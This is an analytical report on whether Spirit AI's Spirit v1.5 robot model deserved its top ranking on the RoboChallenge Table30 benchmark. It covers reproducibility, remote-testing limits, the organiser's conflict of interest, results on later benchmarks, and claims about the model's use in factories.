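The released checkpoint controls the Franka arm as it moves items from a desk into a white basket. To start a test, the user gives Spirit AI's program the name of the task, the location of the checkpoint, an access token and a job number. The job number refers to an evaluation on RoboChallenge, so the program cannot move a benchmark robot until the organisers have scheduled a test.

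Spirit v1.5 succeeded in eight of ten rollouts of this task in the February breakdown. Another ten rollouts would be a weak check. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed at least six times in 97% of such tests, but a model with a true rate of 50% would do so in 38%. Fifty rollouts would distinguish the two rates much better.

This task's checkpoint is also less useful for checking Spirit v1.5's lead than one for pressing the three buttons would be, because the button task contributed most to that lead. On this task, Yakefu and colleagues reported that Microsoft's CogACT, the weakest of the three task-specific baselines, succeeded in six of ten rollouts, one more than π0.5.

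### Checking the full score

To check the score of 66.09, an outsider would have to:

1. **Download the demonstrations.** Hugging Face hosts them, and RoboChallenge supplies a script that converts them to LeRobot, a common format for robot training data.
2. **Fine-tune 29 models.** At the organisers' rate of about a day per task on a machine with eight graphics processors, this takes 29 days, or about 5,600 processor-hours.
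3. **Test the connection.** RoboChallenge's simulated server can reveal mistakes in the code, but not whether the models work on a robot.
4. **Request the evaluations.** RoboChallenge assumes that a request for several tasks comes from a generalist model, so the outsider should submit each task separately under the same displayed name.
5. **Wait for 300 rollouts.** If each takes three minutes, including the time to reset the scene, the robots and testers will be busy for 15 hours, not counting the queue.

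Robot time is available to outside teams. Ye and colleagues obtained 110 rollouts on the ARX-5 for StarVLA-α, for example.

Fine-tuning is the main obstacle to reproducing the result. An outsider would have to guess how long to train, what learning rate to use and which parts of the network to freeze, then choose which saved checkpoint to submit. A company with its own robots can test several checkpoints, but someone without a robot has to rely on validation error, which is a poor guide to success on the tasks.

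Comparing the backbone weights in the released checkpoint with those in the base model would show whether Spirit AI trained only the action head for that task or also trained at least part of the backbone. It wouldn't show the number of training steps, which may vary between tasks, as it did for DM0.

Even if an outsider overcame these obstacles and entered thirty models as good as Spirit AI's, the result would still vary by chance. Based on the variation within tasks in the February breakdown, a second set of 300 rollouts should give a success rate between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases. A result of 45% would therefore be consistent with Spirit v1.5's 50.33%, but only slightly above π0.5's 42.67%.

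A much lower success rate, such as 30%, would be hard to interpret because the cause could be poor fine-tuning, a mistake in the connecting code or an unusually good result in January. A rate near 50% would be more informative because it would show that the public base model can reach that level without Spirit AI's help.

Spirit AI said in its press release that publishing the weights and code lets researchers independently verify its benchmark results. With the files released in January, researchers can do this for one task, if RoboChallenge supplies the robot. For the other tasks, they can try to build models that perform as well, but they cannot test the models that earned the ranking.

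Publishing the remaining checkpoints would fix most of this. At two bytes per weight, 29 copies of the backbone would take up about 230 GB, and the action heads would add to that. That isn't much for a robotics company to share. The company might have commercial reasons not to, since the fine-tuned models are closer to something a customer could use.

### What the organisers cannot see

Even with all thirty checkpoints, outsiders could not be certain that these were the models that ran in January. Entrants run their models on their own computers, so RoboChallenge receives only movement commands. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that an entrant could use a different system from the one it named, or present separately tuned models as a single generalist model. In theory, a person could also help control the robot.

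RoboChallenge's organisers trust entrants and encourage them to publish their models and code, so that other people can test whether the named model can achieve its leaderboard results. Spirit AI has done some of this, but the organisers still rely on the company's word for 29 of the 30 tasks.

This limit of remote testing applies to every outside entry, and there is no sign that Spirit AI misrepresented its model or had a person help it. The results don't look like a person was controlling the robot, since Spirit v1.5 failed every rollout of seven tasks, including wiping a table. In RoboDojo's real-robot tests, expert operators completed every task, although they had purpose-built controls and plenty of practice. An entrant could still hide human help by using it sparingly.

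The limit affects only one side of the comparison with π0.5, because the organisers ran that model themselves and know what controlled the robot.

RoboChallenge's published logs might let outsiders partly check the result without another robot test. If the logs include the images that Spirit v1.5 received in the box task, someone could feed them to the released checkpoint and compare its movements with the recorded ones. An exact match is unlikely because the action head starts from random numbers, but over many runs on the same images, the checkpoint should produce some movements close to those in the log. Close matches throughout all ten rollouts would be good evidence that this checkpoint, or a very similar one, controlled the arm.

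### Stricter rules elsewhere

RoboDojo also lets teams keep a model on their own computers during a test, but has stricter rules for publishing the result. For a verified place on its leaderboard, a team must release the checkpoint it tested, the training and deployment code, the configuration files and instructions for repeating the work. The model must also pass a check on hidden arrangements of the objects. RoboDojo lists results without the required files separately.

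Spirit v1.5's Table30 result would not count as verified under similar rules, because the January release lacks the fine-tuning code and 29 of the checkpoints. A drawback of such rules is that companies wanting to keep their models private may stay away or accept an unverified listing.

Organisers can instead run every model themselves, as Nvidia's staff do for RoboLab-120, a simulation benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* calls this the gold standard in many ways, because a team cannot submit its own run. But this approach limits how many models the benchmark can include. It also requires everyone to trust the organiser, and Nvidia's own newest model was at the top of RoboLab-120.

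### What outsiders have done with the weights

Few people seem to have tried the model at first. In February, the base model's page showed 75 downloads in the previous month, and the box checkpoint's page showed nine. The base model's page showed only one fine-tuned version, which was Spirit AI's own.

At least one outside user has since trained a model on RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, starting from Spirit v1.5's weights. The user apparently kept the backbone and attached a different action head. This experiment can show whether the backbone is a useful starting point, but it does not test the full model as Spirit AI designed it.

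The most substantial outside test is in *RoboDojo*, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, who come mostly from universities. No company takes part in its official evaluation. The researchers fine-tuned Spirit v1.5 and other models, then tested them on 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The real tests used three kinds of two-armed robot, with ten trials per task. Three evaluators scored each trial without knowing which model had run.

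| | Spirit v1.5 | π0.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: score | 0.23 | 11.41 | 80.42 |
| Simulation: success rate | 0.14% | 6.91% | 76.03% |
| Real robots: score | 1.6 | 22.9 | 100 |
| Real robots: success rate | 0.6% | 12.8% | 100% |

Spirit v1.5 came 28th of 30 models in simulation and ninth of ten on real robots, where it succeeded once in 180 trials. π0.5 succeeded 23 times. Spirit v1.5's one success came in ten trials of stacking bowls. It had stacked bowls in all ten rollouts on Table30.

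These results do not contradict the January ranking, because the conditions were very different. RoboDojo supplied 100 demonstrations of each task, a tenth of Table30's maximum. Chen and colleagues also appear to have trained one model for all six tasks on each robot, whereas Table30's task-specific setting allows a separate model for each task. Both differences make the test harder, but they also applied to π0.5.

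Spirit v1.5's result is so low that a mistake in training or connecting it is a real possibility. DM0, another model that its makers had prepared well for Table30, failed all 180 real-robot trials and scored zero. Outsiders had more material to work with for π0.5, because Physical Intelligence has published code for fine-tuning it.

The rescored videos in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* suggest that the connection at least partly worked, since Spirit v1.5 often got at least a quarter of the way through a task. RoboDojo's human evaluators gave it hardly any points, perhaps because they credited only completed steps, while the automated evaluator also counted movement towards the right object. The report lists no successes for Spirit v1.5, but its percentages fit 120 rollouts, not 180, so it probably left out the one successful rollout.

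The same report measures how much progress a robot regains after its largest setback, which it calls the drawdown recovery ratio. This bears on the company's argument that unscripted data teaches a model to recover from mistakes. On real robots, Spirit v1.5 regained 51%, the lowest figure among nine models. In simulation it regained 67% and ranked twelfth of sixteen, its best position on any of the report's eleven measures. This is only weak evidence against the company's argument, because a model with so few successes may have failed to recover for other reasons.

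Spirit AI could help find the cause by fine-tuning its own version of the model for RoboDojo and publishing the settings. If that version did much better on the same robots with the same 100 demonstrations, the low result would be due more to the outsiders' training than to the base model.

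## Has the lead held up on later tests and in workplaces?

Spirit v1.5 held first place on Table30 for no more than a month. China Daily (2026) still reported it at the top on 20 January, with a success rate of 50.33%, but two models had passed it by 10 February. In November, Xu Lisi (2026) wrote in *榜单之外* that the top model had changed several times and that the best success rate had risen from just over 40% to nearly 70% in the benchmark's first year. That puts Spirit v1.5 almost 20 percentage points behind the latest leader, which Xu does not name.

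### Who passed Spirit v1.5 on Table30

The February breakdown in *DM0* gives these results for the task-specific setting:

| Model | Successes out of 300 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DM0 | 186 | 62.00% |
| GigaBrain-0.1 | 155 | 51.67% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 153 | 51.00% |
| π0.5 | 128 | 42.67% |

GigaBrain-0.1, from the Chinese company GigaAI, finished two rollouts ahead of Spirit v1.5, which is effectively a tie. DM0's lead of 33 rollouts is much harder to explain by chance. It is about 4.0 standard errors in the test that counts only chance variation within each task, and 2.7 in the simpler pooled test. Spirit v1.5's January lead over π0.5 was 2.6 and 1.9 standard errors on the same two tests. As in January, the models may have run on different days, and neither test accounts for that.

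DM0 did better than Spirit v1.5 on seventeen tasks, worse on four, and the same on nine. Almost half of the gap came from watering the plant and plugging in the network cable, two tasks that Spirit v1.5 never completed. DM0 succeeded at each in eight of ten rollouts. Spirit v1.5 was clearly better at putting the can opener in the drawer, with eight successes to DM0's three. It also cleared the dining table and sorted the electronic products three times each, while DM0 failed every rollout of both tasks.

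The two big gains fit the weaknesses the benchmark's organisers had found in the first models: a lack of memory and low image resolution. DM0 had extra training to track its progress on the plant task. It also uses 728-by-728-pixel images, in which a network plug would be about nine pixels wide, compared with less than three at RoboChallenge's default size. Even with sharper images, DM0 never managed to scan the QR code, which also requires precision.

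DM0 is also smaller than Spirit v1.5, with about 2 billion parameters in total against 4 billion in Spirit v1.5's backbone alone, so size doesn't explain how it passed Spirit v1.5. The two models also differ in training data and fine-tuning, so DM0's lead doesn't isolate the effect of image resolution or progress tracking. January's ranking didn't isolate the effect of unscripted data either.

### One model for many tasks

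The generalist setting, with one model for all of a robot's tasks, has its own ranking.

| Model | Published | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned by volunteers | October 2025 | 17.67% | 31.27 |
| DM0 | February 2026 | 37.3% | 49.08 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | June 2026 | 45% | 59.83 |

DM0's success rate fell from 62% with a separate model for each task to 37% with one model for each robot. The drop was larger on the eleven tasks for the two-armed Aloha (51% to 20%) than on the six UR5 tasks (72% to 58%). On the task of pressing three buttons in order, DM0 went from nine successes to none.

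The comparison with π0.5 probably makes DM0 look better than it is, since the volunteers had only about 50 demonstrations of each task. Ye and colleagues report that StarVLA-α also beat π0.5 on most robots and task groups.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* compares its model with DM0 and gives DM0 a slightly lower score, 48.43. Qwen-RobotManip's lead in success rate comes to 23 rollouts, the same margin Spirit v1.5 had over π0.5 in January. Its 135 successes also exceed the 128 that π0.5 got with a separate model for every task. In eight months, the best generalist result had come close to Spirit v1.5's 151 in that easier setting.

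### Dexmal's double role

Dexmal, which runs RoboChallenge, developed DM0 with the AI company StepFun. DM0 took first place on RoboChallenge in February.

Some of Dexmal's advantages come from its access to the robots and its experience with them. Its engineers know the robots, the cameras and the usual causes of failure. The company trained DM0 partly on its own recordings from the Franka, the UR5, the ARX-5 and the Aloha, the four types of robot in Table30. In the last stage before fine-tuning, it narrowed the robot data to the types on which it meant to use the model. A company that owns the same robots can also test many checkpoints before submitting one. Any rival with enough money could do all this, and some probably do.

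The conflict of interest is more serious where Dexmal has powers that its rivals lack. As the organiser, it chooses the tasks, schedules the tests, maintains the robots and employs the people who reset the scenes and grade the rollouts. Even an honest tester who knows that Dexmal's own model is running may replace a worn gripper sooner or grade a borderline success more generously.

Several safeguards limit this:

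- **Fixed starting scenes:** testers match the objects to a stored image, so they have little freedom to make a scene easier.
- **Public videos and logs:** anyone can look for a failed rollout that a tester graded as a success. The outside project PRM-as-a-Judge has used these videos to score all thirty tasks again.
- **Published checkpoints:** Dexmal released every task-specific and generalist checkpoint that it tested, with the code to run them. Spirit AI's January release had a checkpoint for only one task.

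Viewers can spot bad grading in the videos, but not extra practice or better maintenance. The checkpoints are a stronger safeguard because a laboratory with the same type of arm could test them without Dexmal's help. A blind test of DM0 and Spirit v1.5 at a site that neither company controls would be better still.

Dexmal's rivals have also won. Spirit AI led in January, and Qwen-RobotManip, entered under the false name "Lira", overtook Dexmal's own model in the generalist setting. Dexmal had no obvious reason to help a competitor, so its interests can't easily explain Spirit v1.5's first place.

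The problem is more visible in the benchmark's second version, Table30 v2. Qi Chengyong (2026), in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*, an enthusiastic article about Dexmal, reports that the company's next model, DM0.5, ranked first on it in August with a success rate of 43.0% and a score of 54.42. Table30 v2 has thirty tasks on four types of robot, one of which is called Dexmal-Mirror. The name suggests that Dexmal now supplies one of the robots as well as the test and the winning model. The 43.0% is not comparable with DM0's 62% on the first version because the tasks and robots differ.

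### RoboArena and Spirit v1.6

Spirit AI returned to first place in June 2026, with a newer model and on a different benchmark. Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, reports the top of the RoboArena leaderboard:

| Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.6 | Spirit AI | 1,924 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | Nvidia | 1,881 |
| DreamZero | Nvidia | 1,763 |

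Nvidia launched Cosmos 3 two days before Spirit AI announced its result. It also helped to develop RoboArena with Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions, so in this case the organiser's interests conflicted with Spirit AI's.

RoboArena's evaluators choose tasks based on what is available at their sites, such as putting a particular toy in a bowl. They run two unnamed models in turn on the same robot in the same scene, then record which did better, so a dark room or an awkward object is a problem for both models. Repeating this at many sites also makes the ranking less dependent on any one laboratory's conditions.

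The ratings come from combining all these results. A model's rating rises when it beats others, and beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one, so two models can be ranked even if they have rarely met. RoboArena's figures look like Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, the chance that one model beats another, leaving out ties, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

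where d is the first model's rating minus the second's. For a gap of 43 points, 10<sup>−43/400</sup> is about 0.78, and P is 1/1.78, or 56%. If RoboArena uses this scale, Spirit v1.6 would be expected to win about 56 of every 100 decisive comparisons with Nvidia's model. Against DreamZero, 161 points lower, it would win about 72.

A 56% chance of winning is a small advantage. If the two models were compared only with each other, distinguishing 56% from an even chance at the usual 5% threshold would take about 250 decisive comparisons. Comparisons with other models add some information, but the first published RoboArena ranking had only 612 comparisons among all its models. Feng gives no margin of error for the June ratings. Jungco (2026), in *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*, sensibly notes that the result does not settle who leads in robotics.

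A model can also earn a high rating while failing most of its tasks. If one robot drops the toy beside the bowl and the other never finds it, the first one wins the comparison. In blind comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues, MolmoAct2 was the best of five VLAs in all six task categories. Its expected score against an average opponent was 58% to 77%, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks.

The June result is weak evidence about Spirit v1.5. Version 1.6 is a different model, and the company had five months to improve it. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Teams can't fine-tune for tasks that RoboArena's evaluators haven't thought of yet, so it tests models without special preparation, while Table30 tests how well teams can prepare a model for tasks they know in advance. Nguyen and colleagues found that rankings without such preparation poorly predicted rankings after fine-tuning.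 RoboArena also uses only the Franka arm, which just two Table30 tasks use.

The win suggests that Spirit AI as a company can compete on more than one kind of test. At least for the newer model, it answers the suspicion that the January result came only from careful fine-tuning on known tasks.

### RoboDojo

RoboDojo, whose first results appeared in July 2026, is the main independent test of v1.5 itself. On its 18 real-robot tasks, Spirit v1.5 succeeded in one of 180 attempts and π0.5 succeeded in 23. Human operators completed every task.

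The failure looks broad in Chen and colleagues' task-by-task results. Spirit v1.5 earned points on only three tasks: stacking bowls, standing up bottles and putting the cap on a pen. It scored zero on all six tasks for the ARX X5, even though arms from the same manufacturer do eleven of the tasks in Table30. π0.5 succeeded in 13% of rollouts on the ARX X5.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between π0.5 and Spirit v1.5. Chen and colleagues tested three of the models, including π0.5, in three separate rounds, and the standard deviation of each model's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Results on single tasks varied far more, by up to about 15 points, so a difference of one or two successes on a Table30 task is weak evidence that one model is better.

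In simulation, RoboDojo also tests how models perform when the background, lighting, clutter and objects change. π0.5's score fell from 20.92 in the standard scenes to 5.82 in the changed ones. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the overall leader in July, fell from 21.98 to 1.57. Spirit v1.5, which scored only 1.60 in the standard scenes, fell to zero. Such drops weaken any claim that a high score on familiar scenes will carry over to a new site.

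The researchers also report that in a task with a key, many models failed to pass the key from one gripper to the other or to line it up, but made the inserting motion anyway. DM0, the best model on Table30 five months earlier, failed all 180 rollouts in this test. It often moved so erratically on the real robots that people had to watch it closely or step in.

Outsiders had prepared both Spirit v1.5 and DM0 for RoboDojo, so DM0's steep drop there makes it harder to blame Spirit v1.5's result on the base model alone. In August, Dexmal's own entry, the newer DM0.5, came first in what appears to be RoboDojo's simulation ranking, with a success rate of 19.34%, according to Qi. Chen and colleagues had got 0.05% from DM0 in simulation. Dexmal had both improved the model and prepared it for the test, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

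Much of DM0.5's advantage came from memory. The model can use up to 60 seconds of history, and Dexmal fine-tuned it with the previous 20 seconds of images. It completed 47% of the memory tasks, while the next-best model completed 12%. RoboDojo gives its five task categories equal weight, so the memory tasks contributed about half of DM0.5's overall success rate. Judging by Spirit AI's description, Spirit v1.5 acts on current images only.

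### RoboColosseum

The largest of the newer tests, RoboColosseum, did not include any Spirit model. Nguyen and colleagues ran it from 17 September to 28 October 2026 in offices, homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

In the part without fine-tuning, no model completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. The models succeeded in 30.7% of attempts on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but in 0.4% of attempts on tasks rated 9 or 10.

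In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 12 and 11 percentage points more progress than the VLAs they were compared with, while Grok 4.7 averaged 7.5 points less. Developers of robot models may therefore soon have to compete with companies that didn't build their models for robots.

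The results were very different after fine-tuning. With 100 demonstrations of each task, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts on the Franka and 94% on a two-armed robot. But no model completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid.

| Test on real robots | Demonstrations per task | π0.5 | Spirit v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table30, one model per task | Up to 1,000 | 42.67% | 50.33% |
| RoboDojo | 100 | 12.8% | 0.6% |
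| RoboColosseum, Franka | 100 | 84.0% | Not tested |
| RoboColosseum, two-armed robot | 100 | 93.6% | Not tested |
| RoboColosseum, humanoid | 100 | 0% | Not tested |

π0.5's success rate ranges from 0% to 94% in this table. The tasks, the robot and the preparation evidently affect the number more than the choice between two good models does. A success rate is therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but it says little by itself about how capable a robot is.

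### In a factory, at the Games and at home

Spirit AI also has results that don't come from benchmarks. Different parties measured them, and nothing links any of them to the v1.5 weights the company published in January.

CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries, uses Spirit AI's robots on a production line for battery packs. The robots plug in the connectors for electrical tests. The companies involved, rather than an outside tester, reported a success rate of 99%. CATL has good reason to know whether the robots work, but it also has an interest in presenting its factories as advanced. The first reports of the project date from December 2025, before Spirit AI released v1.5.

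At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, officials placed Spirit AI first in the office event and second in the catering event. The Games had 51 categories and more than 600 teams from 16 countries, according to Peking University's *PKU-BAAI Team Crowned Champions at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). If each team had entered one category, that would be about twelve teams in each. The first place shows that Spirit AI's robot did better than the others in that event, but it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds, and any placing depends on how strong the field was. The company already had v1.6 by August, so v1.5 is not the most likely model to have competed.

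A September 2026 report gave a 90% success rate on simple tasks in structured living rooms, presumably rooms where furniture and objects are in expected places. The figure appears to be the company's own. It is encouraging, but it may not hold for harder tasks or less orderly rooms. A robot that succeeds at each chore 90% of the time would complete ten chores without a failure only about 35% of the time, assuming its failures are unrelated.

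### How 99% and 50% can both be true

Spirit v1.5's average over the thirty Table30 tasks hides large differences between them. The model stacked bowls in all ten rollouts but failed every attempt to make a sandwich. Had Spirit AI reported only the bowl task, its success rate would have been 100%. Factories are similarly selective for good commercial reasons, choosing a job the robot can do and leaving the others to people or other machines.

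The factory can then make that job easier. The same few types of connector arrive at nearly the same place, under the same lighting, hundreds of times a day. Engineers can add a guide or a better camera and collect data on every failure for months. On Table30, a team gets a fixed set of demonstrations and ten rollouts for each task. Spirit v1.5 failed all ten rollouts of the task of plugging in a network cable. That result is compatible with a 99% success rate on a battery line, because the two jobs have little in common except putting a plug into a socket.

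Retries also raise the success rate. If a robot plugs in a connector correctly 90% of the time, detects each failure and retries once with the same odds, it succeeds in 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 99% of cases. Table30 allows retries too, but a model there has to detect a failure visually, whereas a line that tests batteries can probably detect a bad connection electrically.

Establishing the two figures also takes very different amounts of evidence. A model with a true success rate of 80% will get ten out of ten in about 11% of tests, so ten rollouts can't establish a rate of 99%. It takes about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%. A production line can reach that number in a day or two, so the CATL figure is easy to measure well. Whether it is informative depends on how the companies counted, for example whether they recorded a case where a worker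 first straightened the connector as a success, as a failure or not at all.

Even a 99% success rate may be too low for a factory. A robot that plugs in one connector a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift, so at 99% it fails about five times. Those failures are tolerable if the robot stops and alerts a worker, but much less so if they damage a battery pack or halt the line.

### The sceptics and the company

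Sceptics argue that such robots succeed less often at real sites than in trials, and that orders for them are still mostly for pilots. Several analysts in Zhou Chunmei's Securities Times article *“世界第一”成标配* (2026) are sceptical of the rankings in particular. Zhou counts more than twenty leaderboards for robot models, with no accepted standard among them, so almost every leading company can find one on which it ranks first. The article's examples include Spirit v1.6's place on RoboArena.

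Liu Xingliang, a researcher at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says conditions change outside the test, as when someone moves a table by two centimetres, a bag loses its shape, glass reflects the light, or a person suddenly reaches in. Guo Tao, an investor, adds that companies can tune a model to a benchmark's fixed objects and movements, or adjust the joints of a particular test robot. Adjusting the joints wouldn't work on RoboChallenge, where entrants never touch the robots, but tuning the model might.

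Liu suggests judging a leaderboard by whether its tasks are public, its test material is separate from the training material, others can reproduce its results, and those results hold up in the real world. Table30's tasks are public, and its test material is fairly well separated from the training material, although anyone can see the starting scenes in the published videos. Spirit v1.5's result is hard to reproduce because outsiders have only one of the thirty checkpoints, and RoboDojo is a bad sign for how the model will perform in the real world.

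A contest in Shanghai in November suggests how much work a new site takes. Fifteen teams had 48 hours to get the same open model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, to do three jobs on the same type of robot: picking up fruit and vegetables, putting cosmetics in a clear box, and sweeping rubbish into a bin. One team told Xu that the model succeeded only about 10% of the time after training on the organisers' 647 demonstrations. Some of the fruit was missing from those recordings, the clear box was hard to see, and the arm sagged when it reached far forward.

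The best teams fixed such problems one by one. The team that had measured 10% collected more than 700 extra demonstrations over about seven rounds, focusing on cases where the robot had failed. The winners measured how far the arm sagged at different extensions and adjusted the model's movements to compensate. More data did not always help. Another team added over 100 demonstrations that didn't match the test well and failed to beat its first-round result.

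This contest did not involve Spirit AI, but a factory that buys a robot faces the same kind of work. If every new job needs weeks of extra recordings and corrections, other customers will not quickly match a high success rate at CATL. Spirit AI hopes to sell a better base model, which would reduce that work. The company told AsiaOne that it expects a breakthrough like ChatGPT's as soon as 2027. It can fairly reply to sceptics that any factory starts with a pilot when it adopts a new machine, and that robots at work produce the varied data its models need.

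On the day of the RoboArena announcement, Spirit AI said it had raised another 1.5 billion yuan ($222 million), its fourth round in three months, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. The round suggests some investor confidence, but Zhao Zhijiang of the think tank Anbound told Zhou that some leaderboards serve marketing and fundraising, so the money is not independent evidence that the robots work.

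Repeat orders would be better evidence, especially from customers who have finished a pilot. So would records from several sites showing how many hours the robots worked, how often a person had to step in, and how long Spirit AI's engineers needed to set up each new job.
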